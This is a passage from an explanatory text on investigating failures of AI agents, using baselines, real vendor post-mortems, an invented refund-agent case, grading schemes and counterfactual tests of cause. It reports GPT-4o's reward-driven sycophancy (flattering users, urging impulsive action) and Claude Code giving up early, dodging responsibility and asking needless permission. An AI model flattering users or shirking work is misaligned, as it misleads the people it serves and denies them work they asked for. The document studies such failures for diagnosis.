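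A single reference set can also combine groups with different rates. Suppose the order database updates less often at weekends, and 18 of the 20 old records turned up among 60 claims that arrived on a Monday. The rate is 30% on Mondays but only 0.6% on other days. An old record was therefore fairly ordinary if the failed run took place on a Monday but very rare if it took place on a Thursday, and the overall rate of 5% describes neither day well. Statisticians call this the reference class problem: one event belongs to many groups and can have a different probability in each.

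Kepner-Tregoe recommends comparing the failed run with reference runs that closely resemble it, because this leaves fewer differences to examine, but it leaves the choice of runs to the judgement of the people solving the problem. One drawback of closer comparisons is a smaller sample. If only three earlier claims closely resemble the failed one, and the agent used a current record in all three, the true rate at which it uses old records could still be as high as 63% at the same level of confidence.

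The other drawback is that investigators cannot find a departure in any feature they used to select the reference runs. All 400 claims were above €200, so the comparison cannot show whether claims of that size are unusual. If the investigators had required every reference run to use version 6, the old policy would not have appeared on the list of departures. They should match runs on features they have good reason to set aside, such as the type of request, and leave the suspected causes free to vary.

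It helps to write down the rule for selecting reference runs before examining the failed run, and to repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable set of reference runs. Investigators should also check that the reference runs include the situation that caused the trouble. This customer was claiming a second refund for the same order. Unless some of the 400 earlier claims were also second claims, they don't show how the agent normally handles one.

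## Why expected behaviour is hard to define for a learned system

The lack of earlier second claims in the refund case is one example of why the baseline for a learned system is never complete. The argument for this has five premises:

1. No specification covers most of the inputs a system receives.
2. The same input can produce different outputs.
3. Models, prompts and data change, so earlier runs go out of date.
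4. Failures often come from inputs unlike any in the reference runs.
5. Runs that count as successful contain errors nobody has noticed.

Each premise is true to some degree, and together they rule out a complete baseline. But comparison can still be useful. Providers have traced faults by comparing a few well-chosen features, sometimes after their broader checks had shown nothing wrong.

### Rules cover only some inputs

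A refund policy can set a spending limit, but customers can write anything to the agent that applies it. Nobody can list the right response to every possible message. Specifications therefore rely on general aims such as being helpful, which two careful reviewers may apply differently. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Even so, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the update that made the model flatter its users, acknowledged that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

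Odd behaviour may not break any rule. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A specification is unlikely to limit how often a model mentions goblins, so OpenAI could only compare the rate with earlier use, and at first the rise did not look especially alarming. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reported that by March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, some users were complaining about goblins in "almost every conversation". OpenAI then found that the words were especially common among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions called for playful language, so the model was arguably doing what OpenAI had asked.

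Even when expected behaviour is hard to define, investigators can check the rules that do exist, such as a refund policy's approval limit. Some outputs are also wrong on any reasonable view. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a Thai word appearing in the middle of an answer to an English question, and the company now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change.

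### The same input can give different outputs

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random, a process called sampling. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. Suppose there are only two, and the first scores 2 points higher than the second. At a temperature of 1 the software picks the first token 88% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 98% of the time. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score, so the output should never vary.

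A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download. The lab asked it for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times, at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

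The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the sum is 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference caused by that order can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The server produces the same results when given exactly the same set of requests, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more common explanation that parallel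 processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

An investigator may therefore be unable to reproduce an output from the model version, temperature and random seed alone. The output can also depend on the batch size, which varies with other companies' traffic and is unlikely to be in the deployer's log. The variation in the Feynman example was harmless because both statements about his birthplace are true, but similar variation could determine whether an agent pays a refund or asks for approval.

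Providers can remove this variation if they accept slower answers. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes a run repeatable even at a temperature above zero. These methods help investigators only if the system was already using them when it failed.

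Otherwise, they can compare rates instead of single outputs. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in 2% of repeated runs before an update and 20% after it. Neither version is predictable, but the second is clearly worse. The number of runs needed from each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 2% to 20% takes about 44 runs of each version, while a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. Comparing rates is therefore a good answer to randomness when the change is large, but it can be expensive when the change is small.

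### Reference runs go out of date

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Reference runs from before such an update describe a system that users no longer have. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to an automated method that learns what successful runs look like. Somebody has to verify the successful runs, and they may become outdated as agents and their tasks change.

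Users who kept no records of earlier runs can't easily prove that anything changed. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, had better evidence for a similar complaint in 2026. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she drew on more than 6,800 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which included nearly 235,000 tool calls. In early March she found no cases of the agent giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. Afterwards there were about 10 a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied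 that the setting only removed the reasoning from the screen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later confirmed that quality had fallen and gave other causes, including a lower default level of reasoning from 4 March. Laurenzo's logs were good evidence that the agent's behaviour had changed, but much weaker evidence of why.

Deployers can reduce the problem by staying on a fixed version of the model and sending it the same test prompts at regular intervals. If the results change, something around the model has probably changed. But the prompts have to go through the same product that users have. Anthropic says the faults in Claude Code did not affect its API, through which developers send requests directly to the model, so a deployer who tested only the API would have seen no decline.

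Fixed test prompts also become outdated as people's use of a system changes. OpenAI noted in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Test prompts chosen from the previous year's conversations would have included too few such requests.

### Failures come from unfamiliar inputs

The reference runs tend to be least useful when something unusual has happened, which is when investigators most need them. One of the faults in Claude Code appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour, and most test sessions are never idle that long. The software in the Tempe crash encountered a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, which its design did not account for. Even hundreds of ordinary runs would show little about how either system handled these conditions.

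Investigators can match runs on the features that matter and state how many matches they found. In the invented refund case, if only three of the 400 reference claims were second claims, the baseline for this question is those three claims. If none were, investigators should report that normal runs provide no baseline and rely instead on the policy or on what a competent clerk would have done.

Investigators may not yet know which features matter. For example, few people investigating a coding agent that loses context would start by sorting its sessions by idle time. Investigators will often have to revise their list as they learn more, and they should record each revision.

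### Successful runs contain errors

A run is classed as successful by its result, so it can still contain mistakes. An agent might send a faulty request, read the error message and try again correctly, and the mistake then becomes part of the baseline. Conversely, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that most steps in a failed run are valid when judged individually.

Other errors remain in the reference runs because nobody has caught them. Suppose a shop's agent pays 400 refunds, 20 of them wrongly, and staff notice 12 of the mistakes. The other 388 refunds count as successes, but eight of them, about 2%, are wrong.

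The shop can estimate this hidden share by checking a random sample of the supposed successes against a separate record, such as its bank statements. If it checks 100 payments and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%. If the undetected failures resemble the known ones, they make the successful runs look more like the failed runs, so investigators are more likely to miss a real difference than to find a false one.

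### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's post-mortem of September 2025 shows that a decline in quality can be hard to detect, even for a company with full access to its own system. In early August, users began to report that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The company could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It eventually found three separate faults, none of them in the models.

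| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model start going to servers set up for very long inputs, which affects 0.8% of its requests |
| 25 August | A wrong setting starts to corrupt some output, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters |
| 25 or 26 August | A change to the sampling code exposes a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips |
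| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic sends many more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the sampling change for the Haiku 3.5 model |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the sampling change for the Opus 3 model |
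| 18 September | The routing fix reaches the last of the cloud platforms |

The post-mortem gives both dates for the sampling change.

Anthropic's main baseline consisted of benchmarks (standard test tasks), safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also checked some answers by hand and released changes to a small group first. The company also expected its models to answer equally well on all three types of chip it uses.

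Anthropic writes that these evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests must have made the decline even harder to detect. The following example uses real shares of misrouted requests but invented rates of bad answers. If 5% of ordinary answers and 20% of answers from the wrong servers were bad, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate of bad answers only from 5% to 5.12%. By the formula above, detecting that increase would take more than 500,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. With 16% misrouted, the rate would reach 7.4%, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough.

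About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, though the share of requests affected was much smaller. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a few people had a bad experience for a long time while others noticed nothing, and the combined reports looked contradictory. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the answers users complained about.

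The compiler bug made the baseline unreliable in a different way. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which is why the system looked normal in the months before August. Comparing the system before and after the change would have identified what exposed the bug, but not when the bug began.

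The bug's effects depended on what the chip had just been doing and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. The evidence for Opus 3 was also indirect. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Opus 3 as affected on 12 September. In its post-mortem five days later, the company said only that users' reports of problems with Opus 3 were consistent with the bug.

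Investigators had one excellent baseline, because the faulty operation was meant to find the tokens with the highest probabilities, and that task has an exact right answer. The same code gave the right answer on ordinary processors but sometimes gave a completely wrong one on the specialised chips. Parts of a system can therefore be fully specified even if its answers are not.

### An update that users liked

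OpenAI's failure in April 2025 had a different cause, because its software was working as intended. The company rolled out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

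OpenAI had compared the new model with several baselines before the launch. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and safety evaluations aimed mostly at misuse. Experts also talked to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one.

Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

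OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, so an incomplete specification was not the problem here. The company's launch process had no test to measure whether the model followed that rule.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used in training. The update had added a new reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to increase, based on those ratings. A model that learned to please people could do well on both, so the test was not an independent check on what the training had changed. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

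Adding more users to OpenAI's A/B test would not have solved this, because the test measured the wrong thing and a larger sample would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Anthropic's evaluations in August, by contrast, were not sensitive enough to detect a small decline.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem is more instructive than its other post-mortem because it covers a deliberate change, a programming error and an instruction that had an unexpected effect.

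| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Claude's earlier reasoning disappears on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| New system prompt limits the length of text and answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. A small loss of quality was therefore expected behaviour by the company's baseline. Users compared the agent with the one they had been using in February and reported that it seemed less intelligent. The tests and the user reports both indicated a decline, but at first only the users considered it a failure. Anthropic eventually agreed with them.

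The loss of earlier reasoning was a plain error. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an idle hour, to reduce the cost of resuming the session. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, so the agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its choices. The change passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and trials by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the error hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

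The new length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, but the baseline was too narrow to reveal the problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the limits reduced quality by 3%.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers had trouble defining expected behaviour long before there were language models. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined, which is the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it, from work as done, which is what people actually do with the time, tools and information they have. The two always differ, because no procedure fits every situation and people have to adjust.

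Hollnagel claims that these everyday adjustments explain both why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly. If he is right, an investigator who lists every way a failed run departed from the procedure will mostly find departures that also occur in successful runs.

In the invented refund case, for example, the agent had used an order record more than 24 hours old in 20 of the 400 earlier claims. This rarely does any harm, because few orders change in a day. It matters only when the shop has paid a refund since the last update. That had happened this time, but the agent did nothing unusual with the record.

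Hollnagel's claim is about people and applies only partly to AI systems. Experienced workers usually adjust how they work for a reason, whereas some of a language model's variation comes from random sampling and rounding, which serve no purpose in the task. As he describes for people, sampling can still produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next without any separate fault. But the compiler bug at Anthropic was a distinct defect that produced wrong results and no benefit, so investigators should not assume that every failure is ordinary variability with an unlucky outcome.

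There is also a strong case for keeping the written rule as the standard, because if normal practice defines what is acceptable, a dangerous habit becomes acceptable as soon as it is common. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights, although the design allowed for no damage. The shuttles returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

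An AI agent could normalise a breach much faster, since it may handle thousands of cases before anyone reviews one, so the objection is right about how to judge an event. A rule that protects customers or money should not lapse because an agent often breaks it. Hollnagel's view is more useful for explaining the event, since a rule that an agent breaks in most cases probably conflicts with something else in its instructions, tools or training. The rule may also be at fault. Claude Code's length limits were explicit and easy to check, but they reduced coding quality. An investigator who tested only whether the agent obeyed its instructions would have missed the cause.

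### Hindsight bias

Even when a good standard exists, investigators who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not know how the war ended. Each of the other groups read that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

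People who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. The effect did not depend on the outcome being true. People who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory about 38%, compared with about 21% among those who did not know the ending. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts in the account people considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who had never heard it did.

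When investigators write down the expected behaviour after a failure, knowing what went wrong can influence what they write. Once they know that a shop's refund agent paid twice, "check the payment history before every refund" seems an obvious rule, even if nobody at the shop had ever suggested it.

The post-mortems are open to the same bias. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, its testers' doubts had hinted at something important. That may be true, but to judge it, readers would need to know how often testers had felt that an earlier update was slightly off and it turned out fine. If they had felt this about most updates, the warning was much weaker than it now appears.

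After finding the error in Claude Code, Anthropic's engineers ran a related test in which two of the company's models reviewed the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew which changes to submit, so to learn whether such a review would have helped in March, they would also have to submit many harmless changes and count the false alarms.

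Investigators can use the same design when they show the refund case to clerks without revealing the outcome. They can mix the failed run with similar successful ones and ask the clerks to mark anything the agent should have done differently. If the clerks mark the missing payment check as often in the successful runs as in the failed one, omitting it was normal behaviour for the agent, though the shop may well need a new rule.

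## Grading departures by significance

Comparing a run with a baseline usually produces more departures than investigators can look into, especially if they follow the Department of Energy's advice to consider even changes that seem trivial. They therefore grade each departure by significance. This can mean how rare the departure is, how much harm it could do, or how far it contributed to the failure, and many grading schemes don't separate these meanings.

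### Three scales that can disagree

Rarity is how seldom the event occurs in comparable normal runs, and investigators estimate it by counting. Possible harm is how bad the consequences could have been, whether or not they occurred. Judging it requires knowing what the system can do and who relies on it. Causal role is the difference the event made to this failure, which investigators can establish only by working out what would have happened without it.

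A departure can score high on one scale and low on another. The Thai word that appeared in one of Claude's English answers in 2025 was very unusual but fairly harmless, while GPT-4o's flattery was common and could encourage users to act on impulse. How rare an event is also doesn't indicate whether it caused a failure. Leaving a Claude Code session idle for an hour is ordinary, but in 2026 it triggered the fault that erased the model's earlier reasoning.

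A departure's possible harm can differ from its causal role. In the invented hotel booking, a slow reply from the hotel was harmless in itself but led the agent to book twice. If the agent had also written the customer's full card number into a log, that would have been far more dangerous but unrelated to the second booking.

A single combined score hides these differences. If each scale runs from 1 to 5 and the investigator takes the average, a very rare event that was harmless and irrelevant (5, 1 and 1) gets the same score as an ordinary, harmless event that caused the failure (1, 1 and 5).

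### Grading schemes in use

In change analysis, investigators grade causal role by describing in writing how each difference affected the accident. They do this in the last column of the worksheet, "Evaluation of effect". The worksheet has no column for rarity or possible harm. *Methods for accident investigation*, a Norwegian report on the Department of Energy's techniques as of 1999, reproduces it.

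The same report gives a stricter test for the events on an investigator's chart. The investigator works backwards from the accident and asks, for each event, whether the accident would have happened without it. If it would have, the event is not significant. If not, the investigator asks whether the event was a normal activity with the expected consequences, and dismisses it too if it was. This second question can exclude a real cause. In the invented refund case, the order database returned the latest record it had, as its designers intended, so one investigator might dismiss that event as normal. Another might keep it, because the test also counts an event as significant if it had unwanted consequences.

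Severity scales for AI incidents measure harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. All three are designed to quantify physical, environmental and financial harm. CSET's also covers how often the harm occurs and whether it can be remedied. There is no standard classification, so one company may rate an incident "severe" while another rates the same incident "moderate".

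Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it led to any of four kinds of harm, and the kind of harm affects the reporting deadline. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Legal tests like these help regulators decide which incidents companies must report, but they are too coarse to rank the departures within one incident. The EU test also depends mainly on harm that has occurred, so an investigator can't use it to grade a near miss.

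The U.S. Department of Energy's 2024 standard tells analysts to match the rigour of their work to the potential or actual consequences. Its *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis, Volume II* (2012), which covers reviews of minor events, advises that the breadth of a review should depend more on what could have happened than on what did. It also warns that following every possibility can make a review too large to be practical.

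The shop lost €1,840 in the refund case, but the agent could have paid out up to about €26,000 a day without anyone's approval. The shop handles about 13 claims a day above €200, and version 6 of the policy let the agent pay up to €2,000 on each.

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had a model rate transcript entries from 1 to 5 for how "important or interesting" they were, using a rubric they had written with AI help. This mixes the three scales, because an entry can be interesting because it is rare, dangerous or influential. The ratings were a reasonable way to choose what to read first in more than a thousand long transcripts, but a rating of 5 is not evidence that an entry caused anything.

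The investigators used a second rating for messages between agents, also from 1 to 5, based on how much a message changed what its reader did. This comes much closer to measuring causal role, although it covers the effect on one agent rather than on the attack. To compare the agents' projects, they squared the ratings, so a message rated 5 counted as much as 25 messages rated 1. A few highly rated messages then dominated the totals, so errors in the top ratings would distort the comparison the most.

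### How well graders agree

A grade is of little use if a second grader would give a very different one. The percentage of items on which two graders agree can be misleading when most items get the same grade. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 log entries as harmful, and only four entries are marked by both. They agree on 88 entries: those four and the 84 that neither marked. By chance they would have agreed on 82, so kappa is (88 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.33.

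*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows the same pattern. A model rated the severity of harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts independently judged whether each dialogue was harmful. When ratings of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. *MHSafeEval* describes this as strong alignment, but these kappa values indicate only fair agreement on the scale the paper uses.

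The cut-off matters because graders often differ slightly. When people rated the harmfulness of AI outputs on a five-point scale for *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were by one step. A one-step difference hardly affects a ranking, but a difference between 1 and 2 would reverse the verdict in *MHSafeEval*.

Graders agreed better in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), where an engineer sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes and matched the author on every one. With so few incidents, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 86%. Two incidents involving false legal advice or citations fit the model hallucination class by mechanism and the legal liability class by consequence. Both graders classified them by consequence. Separate scales for cause and harm would have let them record both.

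Detailed written definitions seem to help. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models working from the same definitions were unanimous more often than three people were. In some cases where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, the people had chosen one category when several could apply.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models may make the same mistakes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measured agreement on the sentiment of written comments using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders. Alpha was 0.860 among nine models and 0.779 among people. The models also closely matched the typical human answer, but sentiment is much easier to judge than the importance of an event in a cyberattack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the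 viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and a second copy would probably do the same.

None of these studies measured how well graders agreed on the departures within a single incident. Wijk and colleagues do not report testing whether a second grader would have given their transcript entries the same ratings. An investigator who wants to know the level of agreement will usually have to measure it by having two people grade the same random sample.

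### False flags

Even a good automated check will raise many false alarms in a long log. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal events, a log of 2,000 events will produce about 20 false flags. If only one event matters and the check catches it, that flag is easy to overlook among the false ones.

Wijk and colleagues had this problem when they searched the message board for one type of automated message. They found 351 entries and expected most to be false positives. For messages addressed to a particular agent, they chose a strict rule instead, and suspected it missed a large share of those messages.

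To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%, investigators can use a stricter threshold, dividing 5% by the 2,000 events and flagging only those with a probability of 0.0025% or less. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, misses more of the events that matter. Suppose the check scores each event by how unusual it is. Scores for normal events follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the important event's score comes from a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a mean of 3. Replacing a 1% threshold with the Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off from 2.33 to 4.06 and lowers the chance of catching the important event from 75% to about 15%.

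The stricter threshold also requires far more earlier runs. By the rule of three, investigators would need about 120,000 runs without an event before they could put its probability below 0.0025%. The shop has 400 claims, so even the retrieval of version 6, which occurred in none of them, would not meet the threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of flags that are false. It helps when a log contains many real departures, but it is almost as strict as Bonferroni when there is only one.

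Investigators can also test fewer events. If only 100 of the 2,000 events changed anything, such as by paying money or editing an account, testing those alone would produce about one false flag. But reading an old order record changes nothing, so this filter would have removed one of the main suspected causes in the refund case.

Checking the flagged events a second time, with different evidence, is often a better compromise. If the second check clears 90% of the false flags and keeps 80% of the real ones, about two false flags remain, and the chance of finding the important event falls from 75% to 60%. Investigators should also read some unflagged events at random, much as Wijk and colleagues read randomly selected parts of the transcripts. That can reveal a common type of event that the check misses, but it is unlikely to find a single important event, because a random 100 of the 2,000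 events would include it only 5% of the time.

### Grading the refund case

In the invented case, the shop's investigators wrote their rules for judging possible harm before they examined the failed run. They grade a departure "high" if it removes a check on payments, "limited" if other checks would normally catch the error, and "none" if it puts no money at risk.

| Departure | Rate in 400 earlier claims | Possible harm | Link to other departures | Causal role |
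|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved policy version 6 | 0% (below about 0.75%) | High | None known | Not yet tested |
| Agent did not seek approval | 2% | High | Probably follows from version 6 | Not yet tested |
| Agent used an order record over 24 hours old | 5% | Limited | None known | Not yet tested |
| Agent sent an unusually long reply | 1% | None | None known | Not yet tested |

The long reply only explained the refund terms. If the investigators ranked the departures by rarity alone, it would still come second, ahead of the missing approval and the old order record.

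The missing approval looks grave, but its 2% rate comes from claims that the agent handled under version 7, which told it to seek approval. Multiplying that by the rate for the old policy would make the run look far rarer than it was, so the investigators need the rate under version 6 instead:

P(old policy and no approval) = P(old policy) × P(no approval | old policy)

They look up 200 claims between €200 and €2,000 from two months earlier, when version 6 was in force. The agent paid 196 of them, or 98%, without seeking approval. The combined probability is therefore at most 0.75% × 98%, or about 0.74%, nearly the same as the 0.75% for the old policy alone. Once the agent had version 6, the missing approval was almost certain, so it adds hardly any evidence that the run was unusual.

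Both departures should stay in the table because each needs a different repair. The shop could stop its overnight process from restoring old policies, and it could make the gateway block large payments that nobody has approved.

To fill the last column, investigators have to ask whether the agent would still have paid if one thing had been different. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on investigating failures in high-technology systems, describes this counterfactual reasoning as the way to tell causes from the other circumstances of an incident. The timeline shows that the agent sent the long reply after the payment, so the reply can't have caused it. The investigators could test the other three departures by replaying the run with version 7, a current order record or a required approval. Until they do, readers could easily mistake a guess in that column for a finding. Users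 of the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, an older checklist for accident investigators, avoid this problem by marking unknown items in blue.

### Whether grading prejudges the cause

Critics can object that grading builds the investigator's theory into the evidence. Someone who already suspects the policy store will grade the old policy as important, search its logs more thoroughly and find more wrong with it. *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help*, a training company's course text, acknowledges that what investigators look for depends on how they believe accidents happen, and that any such model excludes other viewpoints.

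Collecting everything without grading it is a poor alternative. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety from the International Labour Organization, compares several approaches to accident investigation. Investigators who gather every possible factor have no criteria for which facts are relevant. If they look instead for a simple chain of dangerous acts and conditions, the result depends heavily on their experience, and they decide which acts were dangerous only afterwards.

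Investigators can limit the bias by writing the criteria before they see the failed run and having two people apply them separately, with each recording their grades before any discussion. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, measured agreement in this way on 150 randomly chosen cases. Perfect agreement can be a sign that the grades were not independent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) disregarded complete agreement between a model and one human grader on one measure because one may have had access to the other's labels.

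These precautions work well against a grader who changes the standard to suit a theory, but much less well when both graders share the theory or it is built into the criteria. The shop's scale for possible harm counts only money, so two careful graders would have marked the long reply "none" even if it had contained another customer's address. Investigators should therefore use the grades to decide which departures to test first, and keep the low-graded ones on the list.

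## From a departure to a cause

In the invented refund case, the investigators have listed four departures but have not yet tested whether any of them led to the payment.

### The counterfactual test

A departure is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for harm. According to Bielefeld University, the philosopher David Lewis proposed the test in 1973 and credited it to David Hume.

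The test is about a single event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls this "actual causality" and distinguishes it from general claims. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer" is about one man. Similarly, the shop's investigators may know that outdated policies often lead to overpayments, but they still have to show that this outdated policy caused this overpayment.

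The test finds far too many causes if it is applied to everything that happened. The shop would have kept its €1,840 if the customer had never written in, or if the shop had never bought an agent. Testing only departures avoids most of these, because ordinary events, such as a customer making a claim, don't depart from the baseline. Some formal definitions of cause similarly exclude imagined alternatives that are less normal than what happened.

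### Where the simple test fails

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. If either were removed, the forest would still have burned, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

The test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In an example Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly broke the bottle, but the test doesn't count it as a cause because the bottle would have broken anyway.

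Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases. In Halpern's simplified version of 2015, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they really were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

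The important addition is the freezing of other facts in the second condition. In Halpern's notation, the condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

which means that the outcome φ fails to occur when X takes a different value x′ and the variables W keep their actual values w. W can also be empty, and the condition is then the ordinary but-for test.

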